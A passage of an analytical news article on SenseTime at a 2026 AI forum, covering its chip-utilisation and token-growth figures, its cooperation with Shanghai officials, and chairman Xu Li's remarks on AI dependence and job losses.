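These are company figures and can't be attributed to Yang. NetEase names no speaker for them, and 智东西's fuller account of the forum, *商汤大装置WAIC发成绩单* (2026), attributes the chip figures to Xuan Shanming, SenseCore's chief technology officer. The reports don't give the share of capacity the chips were using before the improvement. If it was 20%, the improvement would raise it to between 37% and about 50%. They also don't identify the Nvidia chip, and the H series ranges from the powerful H200 to the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules. SenseTime also forecast 25-fold growth, aiming for 10 trillion tokens a day by the end of the year. If that compares December with January, it began at about 400 billion a day and still had to quadruple its July volume.

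Neither NetEase nor 智东西 reports any remark by Yang on safety, ethics or regulation, and the Securities Times reports none from the day before. But all three contain an almost identical sentence about chip utilisation, and NetEase and 智东西 also share a long passage about another speaker, so the reporters evidently worked from the same company material. If Yang said something about governance and SenseTime left it out of that material, all three would have missed it.

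The officials present included the deputy head of Shanghai's data bureau, who spoke of building AI infrastructure for the city government, and a deputy head of Xuhui district, who joined Yang to launch a local version of the Galaxy Plan. Shanghai's planning authority had developed a model with SenseTime and was using it in more than 40 settings. The cooperation shown here between SenseTime and the state consisted of contracts, land and chips, with public bodies as the company's partners and customers.

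On 17 July, the opening day, SenseTime's chairman Xu Li said that a good AI product should help people grow and not make them dependent on it, according to the technology site IT之家. He said AI had to develop within safety boundaries, and his idea of safety included a product's purpose, which should be to strengthen people and not replace them. He admitted that some jobs would disappear, especially routine jobs that involve passing information between computer systems. He cited a World Economic Forum estimate that 92 million jobs could disappear by 2030 while 170 million new ones appeared.

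Xu Li was talking about people who depend on AI, while Yang was talking about an industry that depends on foreign hardware. These concerns can conflict within one company, because SenseCore does better when its customers use more tokens, and a product that people cannot stop using uses many. Much of the growth may come from agents doing office work, which need not make anyone dependent. But in the remarks that IT之家 reported, Xu Li did not say how SenseTime would recognise a product that creates dependence or whether it would turn away the revenue.
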